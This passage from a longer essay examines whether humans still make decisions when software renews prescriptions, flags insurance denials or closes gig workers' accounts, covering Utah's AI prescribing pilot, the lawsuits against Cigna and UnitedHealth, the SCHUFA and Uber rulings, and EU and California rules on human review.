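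The policy office also decided against requiring the software to see a patient's full medical record, partly because about a fifth of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and might lose access. Instead, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and ask those who decline both for a reason. It wanted flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, taken off the list, and extra questions about bleeding added for patients on blood thinners. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides from the State of Utah for its medical board, reports that one drug has been removed and that the pilot now has better record requirements and clearer terms on liability. In the slides, the state also asks the board to help assess about 40 proposals for new pilots.

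### The doctors' objections and the state's replies

On 20 April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The 11 members who signed the letter complained that they learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that each refill requires a clinician to reassess the patient, adjust doses and watch for side effects, and that patients might otherwise stay on outdated treatment for years.

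The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch. This answers the board's concern about the first phase but not about the third, in which most renewals would reach the pharmacy without a doctor seeing them. The policy office has since set up a joint working group with the board.

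The state gave a better reply in its May memo, arguing that ordinary renewals often involve little judgment. In many practices, a covering clinician works through a queue of requests with limited review of each patient's tests or recent history. Utah also lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill of some drugs without the prescriber's authorisation. If renewals usually happen this way, the board was defending a reassessment that many patients never received. The office conceded that the comparison is limited, since a pharmacist usually meets the patient and long-term records matter most in chronic disease. It also had no precise national data on how carefully doctors review renewals.

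Most of the profession's objections are about what the software can do. In a June letter to the board, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement between software and reviewers doesn't prove that the software is safe on its own, and that reviewers may trust it too readily. Both points are sound, and better evidence could answer them. But the College would oppose autonomous renewals until there is independent evidence of safety "accompanied by appropriate physician oversight", so it would want a physician involved even if the evidence were perfect. The AMA's John Whyte told Fortune (2026) that medicine is "about judgment, context, and accountability" as well as answers. Neither the College nor Whyte explains what a patient whose blood pressure has been steady for five years would lose if software as accurate as a physician renewed the same pill.

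### Diagnosing diabetic eye disease

Eight years earlier, in April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to give a diagnostic result without a clinician also interpreting the image. It detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. A staff member at an ordinary clinic photographs the patient's eyes. The software then reports either that the patient has more than mild disease and should see an eye specialist, or that the patient should be tested again in a year.

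Michael Abràmoff, the ophthalmologist who founded the company, and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites to test the software, and could analyse results for 819. It detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease (its sensitivity), missing about one in eight. It correctly cleared 90.7% of the other patients (its specificity) and referred about one in eleven of them unnecessarily. These results describe a 2018 system and are a poor guide to what current software can do.

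The product is now called LumineticsCore, and the FDA has authorised competitors. American clinics have had a billing code for this kind of automated examination since 2021. Early use was modest. Kevin Wu and colleagues found more than 10,000 US insurance claims for AI diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy up to June 2023, while tens of millions of Americans have diabetes.

In the trial, a separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, so the researchers could tell when the software was wrong. The Utah pilot has no such check and mainly measures whether Doctronic's doctors agree with the AI. When they disagree, the doctors may be the ones who are wrong.

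The eye software also leaves treatment to a specialist, following the usual division between diagnosis and management. But people had to decide in advance how severe the disease must be before the software refers someone and how many missed cases they would tolerate, since neither can be determined from a photograph.

### The federal bill to let AI prescribe

Utah could waive only its own rules, and federal law still reserves prescribing to licensed practitioners. The FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical decisions. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

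Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the Healthy Technology Act on 7 January 2025. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), the federal definition of a "practitioner licensed by law" would include some AI systems. A system would qualify if a state statute authorised it to prescribe the drug in question and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised the system. PolicySoup's *H.R. 238 (119th) Bill Overview* shows the bill in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, where it remained in July 2026. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

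Doctronic would probably not qualify under the bill, because Utah has given it a temporary waiver rather than a statute authorising it to prescribe, and there is no public sign that the FDA has authorised it. The bill goes further than Australia's deeming laws because it would make the program itself a practitioner, so its prescriptions would not need to be issued in a person's name.

### Whether the doctor's role has shrunk

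On one reading of these cases, renewing a prescription and grading a retinal photograph were never part of what makes someone a treating doctor. Doctors did them because they held the licence and owned the equipment, much as umpires once tracked the ball because nobody had suitable cameras. This seems right for the eye examination, which is meant to find out whether the retina is damaged. A patient has no reason to prefer a less accurate answer because it comes from a doctor.

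On the other reading, the role has become smaller. The American College of Physicians makes the best case for this, pointing out that a refill request can give a doctor a chance to notice that a patient's condition is worsening. It can also lead the doctor to ask whether the patient still wants the treatment. Someone who started an antidepressant after a divorce may no longer need it three years later. Doctronic's software can renew the drug or refer the case, but it cannot change the plan. If its questions uncover no problem, the patient may go on taking the drug without anyone asking whether to stop.

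The two readings are partly compatible. The doctor's legal role in Utah has shrunk, at least for the length of the pilot, because software may now do something that previously only licensed people could do. Whether anything worth keeping has been lost depends on what doctors did with renewals before. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning renewal requests to doctors or to the software, then counting how often patients stopped or changed a drug over the following year. If the numbers were similar, renewing prescriptions was probably just a task bundled with the role. If changes became much rarer with the software, and the periodic visits that the pilot requires did not make up for it, then doctors had been doing more than approving refills.

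Such a study could also support a claim about capability, since better software might raise the question of stopping a drug as often as a good doctor does. It would at least show whether doctors had been exercising judgment that could be lost when software renews prescriptions.

### Making the claim before the handover

A sceptic will notice that the first reading is convenient for defenders of the constitutive claim. Before 2018, they might have counted diagnosis among the judgments that make someone a doctor. After software began diagnosing eye disease, they could call it measurement. If Utah's pilot succeeds, they could say that prescription renewals were only paperwork. If they drop each act from the list as soon as software performs it well, their claim can never be wrong, and it gives no guidance about the next act.

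The defender can fairly answer that a handover shows only that the rules have changed. But the claim is supposed to identify decisions in which people lose something when the holder stops judging. To be testable, it has to identify them beforehand, using features that anyone can check. Three look promising:

| Act | Can a later test show whether the answer was right? | Does it only continue an earlier human decision? | Is it easy to reverse? |
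|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | Yes | No | A referral is, a missed case may not be |
| Renewing a prescription | Partly | Yes | Usually |
| Choosing between aggressive treatment and palliative care | No | No | Often not |
| Sentencing someone to prison | No | No | Not for time already served |

The first feature matters most, because a better instrument can replace a judgment that only establishes a fact. The criminal jury is a hard case because it also decides questions of fact. Usually no later test settles those questions, so in practice the jury's verdict lacks this feature. But if a reliable recording did settle one, anyone who still wanted a jury would need another reason, such as the view that citizens should judge one another as equals.

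A renewal continues a treatment that a clinician has already judged suitable, so the software only extends the effect of that judgment. This justification weakens with time. If software has renewed a prescription for ten years, the prescription rests on a judgment made about the patient a decade ago. The pilot's limit on renewals without a medical visit is a safety measure, but it also keeps the clinician's judgment recent enough to justify the renewal.

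If a decision is easy to reverse, mistakes will probably do less harm, but that mostly bears on whether the AI is capable enough to make it. Easy reversal bears on the claim that deciding is the work of the role only if it means that a person will then consider the matter. Patients have access to a doctor's judgment if they can insist on seeing a doctor, even if they rarely do, but not if they can only ask the software to try again.

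These features fit renewals and eye examinations partly because those cases suggested them, so a fair test needs an act that nobody has handed over yet. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle hopes to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss to the approved list. That would raise new safety questions but leave the first two features unchanged, so a defender of the constitutive claim should have no objection in principle. Starting a patient on an antidepressant would be different, because there would be no earlier decision to continue, and no later test could show whether this patient should have accepted the side effects for a chance of feeling better. The defender should predict that patients would lose something if software made that choice and a doctor only signed it. If patients who knew exactly how the decision was made did just as well and missed nothing, the defender should admit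 that the prediction failed, rather than claim afterwards that first prescriptions were never really a doctor's job.

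## Doctors' sign-off on automated insurance denials

The doctors who approve renewals in Utah's pilot protect patients only if they actually consider each renewal. American health insurers have relied on similar approvals for years, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Reporting on Cigna, one of the largest insurers, suggests that its doctors were deciding in name only, approving refusals without judging them. The lawsuits that followed concern how much thought a decision needs, a question the majority in *Pintarich* left open.

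### Fifty denials in ten seconds

In 2021 Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had persistent bone pain. His doctor suspected a lack of vitamin D, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". The denial letter carried the signature of a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims. In March 2023 ProPublica, which investigated Cigna with The Capitol Forum, reported that this director had denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

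The system behind the letter was called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Former employees and internal documents described it as working like this:

1. Cigna kept a list of tests and treatments, with the conditions for which it would pay for each.
2. Software compared incoming claims with the list and flagged any that did not match.
3. Medical directors received the flagged claims in batches.
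4. They signed the denials electronically, without opening the patients' files.

One former Cigna doctor said of signing off on denials, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

An ordinary denial, which a nurse screens and a medical director reviews, could cost Cigna a few hundred dollars, so Cigna often paid small claims because that was cheaper than refusing them. PXDX made refusals cheap. In 2014 Cigna's officials estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would let them turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that they had been paying, and save about $2.4 million. Spending five minutes on each of the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for two months. Real review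 would therefore have helped many patients whose claims a careful doctor would have refused, because Cigna would have found it cheaper to pay those claims, and everyone who pays premiums would have covered the cost.

Van Terheyden appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because Van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although patients need a test to find out whether they have one. An outside doctor then read the records and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. The second Cigna doctor at least seems to have considered the claim, but still got it wrong. The complaint about the first refusal, by contrast, would apply even if the test had been a waste of money.

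Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine tests, and that no patient loses care, since the reviews take place after treatment. In a formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) admitted using the process to determine whether some services were medically necessary, but denied that it was an "algorithm". Cigna defends the process more fully in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where it maintains that its directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but does not give another.

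Cigna's best argument is that experts had already made the judgment when they wrote its coverage policies, much as baseball's officials did when they chose the strike zone, so checking a code against a list is clerical work. That would be a good defence of refusing claims with the wrong code, which Medicare does automatically. But Medicare's system does not reject claims on medical grounds. Cigna told van Terheyden that he had not needed the test, though nobody had looked at his case and reached that conclusion.

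### A doctor who only pushes the button

Patients sued Cigna in a California federal court in July 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. California law also allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, to deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna argued that it had met both requirements because doctors had signed the denials.

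Judge Dale Drozd rejected this argument in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that Cigna's reading of the plans, which in effect let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", conflicted with their plain language. He read the state law the same way. His ruling strongly supports step 3, that merely passing on a system's answer is not judging. But at this stage he had to assume that the patients' allegations were true, including the 1.2 seconds, and no court has yet found that Cigna's doctors worked this way.

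Drozd dismissed the patients' claims for unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to the money. He let some of them continue with claims about how Cigna had reached its decisions, and they can seek an order changing the practice. A patient can therefore pursue a claim over the lack of a doctor's judgment without proving that a careful doctor would have approved payment, and in that respect the ruling passes the equal-accuracy test.

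Drozd also held that federal law on employee benefits did not override California's rule, partly because the rule changes the bargains insurers may offer. Californians can no longer buy a cheaper policy under which a program decides whether care is medically necessary. Some people might want that policy, just as some companies might want a machine to arbitrate. But the case for allowing it is weaker here, because employers chose these plans and few employees will have known how Cigna reviewed claims.

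Three of the six original plaintiffs could not pursue the claims about PXDX because Cigna produced unrebutted evidence that it had not used PXDX on their insurance claims. Another left that August under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The remaining two, Samantha Dababneh and Randall Rentsch, want to represent everyone whose insurance claims Cigna denied in this way. By that August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The parties proposed that the plaintiffs request a class action by 29 October 2026, and the court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

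### UnitedHealth's forecasts of recovery

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it cut off payment for care based on a program's forecasts instead of doctors' decisions. The patients were in Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers cover older Americans at public expense. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth uses the program, nH Predict, to forecast how long a patient will need care in a nursing facility after a hospital stay.

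UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum called the tool "a guide" for telling families and providers what care a patient may need, and said that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. If that is accurate, nH Predict assists the people who decide. But the health news site STAT reported that managers set staff a goal of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the program's forecast, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. An employee with that goal could consider the whole file carefully and still have almost no freedom to disagree with the program.

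The judge dismissed several of the claims but allowed those for breach of contract, because UnitedHealth had promised in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth then asked the court to resolve first whether it had used nH Predict in place of its medical directors for the named patients, but the court refused to split the case. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued in March, requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about whether it designed the tool to replace physicians' decisions, how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool, and how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations. UnitedHealth does not have to produce the source code, which seems right because the code can show how the program made its forecasts but not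 whether anyone was free to reject them.

The court also cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is suspicious, but doctors applying a stricter policy to each patient could also have caused it. The widely repeated 90% error rate is weaker evidence because it comes from the plaintiffs' allegation about how many denials were reversed on appeal, and people tend to appeal the denials they think are wrong.

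The plaintiffs propose measuring their loss in one way as a "price premium," the extra amount they paid for insurance that UnitedHealth did not run as promised (*Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). To calculate it, somebody would have to estimate how much less people would pay for a plan that let a program decide, which would put a price on a doctor's judgment.

In September, Potter (2026) complained in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that old allegations in the case were circulating as news. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to ask for a class action and expected the case to be ready for trial in about December 2027.

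### California's SB 1120

In 2024 California passed Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which added rules on software to the law that Drozd later applied. Under the act, which took effect on 1 January 2025, an AI system or other software tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may decide whether care is medically necessary.

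SB 1120 specifies both who must decide and how. The clinician must decide by "reviewing and considering" the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's medical history where it applies, and the patient's individual circumstances. A medical director who signs fifty denials in ten seconds has not done this, so the law could apply to a clinician who signs without reading. If the law specified only who must decide, a signature would easily satisfy it, unless judges read it as Drozd read the earlier rule.

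Proving a violation would be harder. Regulators can inspect the tool, and they could ask for records of which files a clinician opened and for how long. Those records would expose Cigna's alleged practice, but not a clinician who opens each file for a minute and then accepts the program's suggestion out of habit. The state law also doesn't cover many patients, because federal law generally prevents state insurance rules from applying to Medicare Advantage and to employers that pay their workers' claims themselves.

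SB 1120 lets software approve claims on its own. If a decision required a clinician's judgment to count as one, neither automatic approvals nor automatic denials would be decisions, yet nobody sues over an automatic approval. This suggests that legislators mainly wanted to protect patients from wrongful refusals, which is a concern about results. A defender of the constitutive claim can answer that insurers owe patients a clinician's attention, and that a patient whose claim is paid has no reason to ask for it. That answer fits the weaker version of step 2, since it lets an approval made without anyone's judgment stand unless someone objects.

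### When a credit score is the decision

California's law and Drozd's ruling both focus on the person at the end of the process. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered an earlier step. A German woman had been refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her lender a poor score. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and delete some of her data. It told her the score and roughly how such scores work, but kept the weight of each factor secret.

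The case concerned Article 22, the EU's restriction on solely automated decisions. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held instead that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to grant a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

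To close a legal gap, the court treated SCHUFA's score as the decision, which put the duties on the company that could explain it. If only the lender's refusal had counted, a bank employee's signature might have been enough to take it outside Article 22, and the borrower would have had to ask for an explanation from a bank that did not know how the score was calculated. By the same reasoning, Cigna's decision would be the software's flag, and UnitedHealth's would be the forecast if staff had to stay within 1% of it.

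This makes it harder to pass off an automated decision as a person's, because a court can ask how closely the final answers follow the system's output without finding out what the reviewer was thinking. But it fits poorly with the constitutive claim. The court called the score a decision because of its effect on the borrower, although nobody at SCHUFA had judged her application. That is closer to Justice Kerr's approach in *Pintarich* than to the majority's. The court's reasoning also leaves a difficult case, in which a loan officer reads the whole application and concludes, for good reasons, that the score should count heavily. The officer has judged the application, but the score may still be a decision under Article 22.

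The real decision can also come earlier than a score. In *Does the human still make the decision?*, benjosaur, a blogger who works on AI in government, gives the example of software that sorts the public's responses to a consultation into themes. Ministers choose the policy, but the themes have already narrowed the policies that seem reasonable. Cigna's list also reflected an earlier decision. The officials who added the nerve test in 2014 knew roughly how many claims they were refusing and how much that would save, so they made a real decision about nerve tests in general, but not about any particular patient.

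### Evidence on whether reviewers judge

Many governments require human oversight of algorithms on the assumption that people will catch the mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight they require. Green argued that the requirement can make matters worse by reassuring the public about a faulty system and shifting blame to the person reviewing it. He proposed requiring agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it is appropriate for the task and that the proposed oversight works. His argument doesn't show that human judgment is worthless, but it is a reason not to assume that a reviewer has judged a case just because a policy requires it.

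Experiments support part of this. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced fell from 82% to about 45%.

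Training may not stop doctors from being misled by AI errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI. Each worked through written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases averaged 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had none.

Both studies were small, and the participants knew that no patient depended on their answers. The researchers also chose the errors to test deference, so the results cannot show how often deference causes harm in practice. A radiologist who accepts a bad suggestion has still looked at the scan, whereas Cigna's doctors reportedly signed denials without looking at the evidence. But the studies show that access to the evidence is not enough to make a reviewer's answer independent.

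People do not always defer to AI. In the Kenyan trial, clinical officers usually did not fully follow even the AI's most serious alerts. This may be because people tend to do whatever takes less work. In Kenya, following an alert could mean changing a treatment plan. At Cigna, doctors could agree with the software in one click but would have had to open a file to disagree.

A reviewer may also lose the skill needed to disagree with the AI. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had begun using AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies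 each.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, or the doctors may have been busier. Three months is also a short period, and the study cannot show whether the skill would have come back. If the decline was real, it matters more for reviewers than for doctors who always have the AI available. Someone who can no longer think a decision through without the system will find it hard to meet Parsons and Rodman's condition that clinicians do so.

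### Signs that a reviewer has decided

No outsider can observe whether a reviewer has judged a case, but several things make it more or less likely. A court or regulator could check five of them:

| Sign | What to check | Cigna's PXDX reviews, as ProPublica reported them |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the file | Whether the reviewer opened it, and what it contained | Doctors did not open patients' files |
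| Time | Time per case, compared with how long a careful reading takes | 1.2 seconds on average |
| Competence | Whether the reviewer knows the field and can still do the work without the system | Licensed doctors, but the process gave them little chance to use their training |
| Power to refuse | Targets, pay or discipline that depend on agreeing with the system | Monthly scorecards showed how many cases each doctor had handled |
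| Record of refusals | How often reviewers overrule the system, and why | Unknown |

These signs don't depend on who wrote the first draft, so a judge who reads and tests a law clerk's opinion can meet all of them. The same signs would apply to the Uber staff who reviewed drivers' dismissals. Failing one badly can be enough to show that nobody judged the case. For example, a doctor who never sees the file cannot have weighed its contents, however much time and authority they have. Meeting all five is weaker evidence that someone did judge the case, because a reviewer with an open file and plenty of time may still not be paying attention.

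The record of doctors' refusals to sign denials is the easiest sign to misread, because a lack of refusals is as ambiguous here as it is for the AAA's AI Arbitrator. A quota for refusals would only encourage reviewers to overrule the system at random. A better check is to add to each batch a few claims that independent doctors have already agreed the insurer should pay, with the reason visible only in the patient's file. Reviewers who click and submit would deny all of these claims, most of which they would catch by reading the files.

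## Dismissing a worker

The best-known rule against management by machine, attributed to a 1979 IBM training manual, is that a computer "can never be held accountable" and therefore "must never make a management decision". A company that followed this rule would not let software make decisions about budgets and promotions, as well as dismissals.

### A training page that IBM cannot find

*A computer can never be held accountable* (Willison, 2025) traces the line to a photograph of a page, which a Twitter user posted in February 2017. The page was reportedly found among the work papers of somebody's father, and a flood destroyed it in 2019. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding it, though branch offices often produced material that nobody archived. On IBM's own website, *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025) credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual,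 1979", but that credit probably repeats what was already circulating online. The page may well be genuine, but nobody can check now that the original is gone.

The line is about accountability, not the constitutive claim that deciding is the work of the role. A director could satisfy the demand for accountability by accepting full responsibility for every dismissal while a program still chose whom to dismiss.

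Bonderud quotes a consultant, Guy Pearce, who warns that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". That is a good reason to name one person who will answer for the program, but naming someone doesn't make that person the one who decides. A comment on Andy Masley's blog argues that AI systems can already be held accountable, because the only purpose of accountability is to change bad behaviour and developers do that by training them. This works if accountability has no other purpose. But a worker who has lost a job may also want somebody to admit a mistake and regret it, and retraining a model does not provide that.

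### The Uber and Ola rulings

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three linked judgments on claims by drivers against two ride-hailing companies, Uber and Ola Cabs. Uber had sent four of the drivers messages saying that it had closed their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. They relied on Article 22 of the EU's GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions.

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, describes the process that Uber put forward in its defence:

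1. Fraud software applied dozens of rules to the drivers' data and flagged suspicious activity.
2. Two members of Uber's operational risk team made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to look at other facts as well as the software's findings, and to confirm or rule out fraud.

This procedure is respectable on paper, and a lower court had accepted it. The appeal court overturned that finding, as the barrister Turner (2023) points out. It held that Uber had failed to show how its staff had influenced the result, though it did not catch them approving closures unread. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, Uber never showed that the checks by its team in Kraków were much more than a "purely symbolic act". The judges also had no example of the team speaking to a driver after a first warning and then deciding whether to close the account.

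Three of the four drivers won on this point. Uber had not contacted them, and its messages to them gave no details of what they had supposedly done. The fourth driver lost. Uber said it had interviewed this driver before closing the account, which nobody disputed, and the court accepted that a person had probably been involved.

Because it is hard to know what a reviewer was thinking, the court left Uber to prove that its reviewers had done something. This was sensible, since Uber had the records and the drivers had only a message on their phones. In the Quebec arbitration, by contrast, the judge had to infer from invented citations how the arbitrator had worked.

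An interview is still imperfect evidence that a reviewer has judged the case. One reviewer may have decided before the interview starts, while another might study a driver's routes for an hour and reach a careful conclusion without calling anybody. But without a call, the second reviewer cannot learn that the driver took a long detour because a road was flooded, unless the data record it. Companies may also conclude from the ruling that a short call to each driver could be enough to take a closure outside Article 22.

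The Ola judgment was mainly about access to data. Drivers in the United Kingdom wanted to know how Ola allocated trips and how it calculated the "fraud probability score" and earnings profile it kept on them. According to WageIndicator, the court ordered Ola to give them access and said that human monitoring must be more than token. It also ordered Uber to explain its decisions, and held that trade secrets did not justify refusing to explain them at all. Uber did not fully comply, and in October 2023 a Dutch court found that it owed penalties over two of the drivers. Their union, ADCU, put the penalties at €584,000.

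### What the 2026 fine was for

Uber had human reviewers in the 2023 case, but in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 over suspensions and closures in which it found that nobody had taken part. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber's systems had temporarily suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. The investigation began with a French complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

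Uber says that it will appeal and that it never automated permanent closures. It also says that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The company told the Associated Press that the authority had examined policies "discontinued years ago" and that people now review such decisions (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). If people did review the permanent closures, Uber would have to show what those reviewers contributed, the same question that arose in 2023.

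The ratings are an unusual case because people had judged these drivers many times. But each passenger had judged only one ride, on things like conversation and braking, and none had considered whether the driver should lose their work. Software removed a driver based on hundreds of these small opinions. Someone at Uber presumably decided what rating was too low, but they decided it for drivers in general.

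The fine also weakens the IBM line, because the authority punished the company for letting a computer decide, even though it could not punish the computer.

### Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive

Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions and has exceptions, for instance where the person has explicitly consented. The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive is stricter. Its Article 10 requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any decision that does equivalent harm, with no exception for consent.

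The directive does not define what it means for a human being to take a decision, so the two staff in Kraków might claim to have met the requirement. But Article 10 also requires the platform to employ enough people to oversee the software and to give them the training and authority to override it. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for overriding the software, so a reviewer who could lose a bonus for disagreeing with it is a problem under the directive, even if that reviewer reads every file. Under Article 11, workers can ask for an explanation and a review, and the platform normally has two weeks to reply.

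These protections cover self-employed people as well as employees. That matters in the Netherlands because the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined in January 2026 to treat all Uber drivers as employees, according to the EU agency Eurofound. "Dismissal" is therefore a loose term for closing a driver's account, although the driver loses the income either way.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, four of the 27, did so, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten more had finished consulting or published a work plan, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*,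 counted eight governments that had not published a draft, including those of Germany and Denmark. The European trade union confederation had warned in its guide for national negotiators that workers could end up with "empty rights on paper" (ETUC, 2026). Most of the roughly 43 million people in the EU who work through platforms do not yet have the directive's rights in national law.

Simet and Bacciarelli support the rule mainly with evidence of mistakes. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those said they were later cleared. These figures are self-reported, and workers with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Even if the true figure were half as high, it would be a strong reason to have somebody check. But that reason depends on how accurate the software is, so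 better software would remove it.

### California's two bills

California's legislature first tried to restrict automated dismissals in 2025 with SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". The bill would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. It would also have barred them from using such systems to infer workers' religion or punish them for joining a union, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025).

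Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that October. He shared the concerns behind it but, according to the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips, thought it was too broad, duplicated existing rules, and could harm businesses. Employers' groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected to the cost, particularly for small firms. These objections were about how many ordinary tools the bill would have covered, including those for scheduling, and did not defend letting software fire people.

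Senator Jerry McNerney brought back a narrower version, SB 947, in February 2026. Newsom signed it on 30 September, along with several other AI bills that unions had demanded. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that union leaders had tied their support for any presidential campaign to these bills, so politics may have influenced Newsom's change of mind as much as the redrafting did. The law applies from 1 July 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

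Under SB 947, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to fire or discipline someone. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other information, such as a manager's evaluation, peer reviews or the personnel file. Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026) reports that the worker must also receive written notice, a description of the data the system used, and the name of a person who can explain the decision further.

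Requiring a reviewer to "corroborate" a dismissal is a weak check, because the reviewer can usually find some support for it. Most personnel files contain a late arrival or a lukewarm appraisal. Someone deciding whether to dismiss the worker would also look for reasons to keep them. The contact person has to explain the decision but not reconsider it. In these respects the California law demands less than the European directive, although it covers ordinary workplaces as well as platforms.

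The law also fits oddly with the rest of California's employment law. Employment there is normally "at will", so an employer may dismiss someone for a bad reason or none, but not for an illegal reason such as race. From July 2027 a manager will be free to fire a worker on a whim but not on the output of a program alone, even a carefully tested one. This will seem absurd to anyone who thinks the law is meant to improve decisions. It makes more sense if workers are entitled to have a person do the firing, but then it is hard to say what they gain from a person who owes them no reasons.

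### Three things a manager might add

Rules set by others require a judge or an arbitrator to consider the case. A manager who can dismiss workers at will has no such duty, so anyone who argues that deciding is the work of the manager's role has to show this from what managers do.

Committing the organisation is one candidate for the part of a dismissal that cannot be delegated to AI, but companies already let software commit them. A company can act only through someone or something it has authorised, and a dismissal ends a contract in its name. An online shop is bound by a sale that no employee has looked at, and an airline's system can cancel a booking. If a company authorises a program to end employment contracts, those dismissals also take effect, because committing the company requires authority but not thought.

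Another possible reason to leave the decision to a manager is that someone should face the worker. Many people would think less of a manager who dismissed a colleague of twenty years by automatic message, even if the reasons were sound. Susienka's argument about criminal sentences applies here too, because losing a job can change the course of a life. Yet the person who faces the worker need not be the one who decides. In large companies, a board often decides on redundancies and a line manager, who may have argued against them, delivers the news. If this practice is respectful, that is because of how workers are told, and a manager could tell them about a program's decision in the same way.

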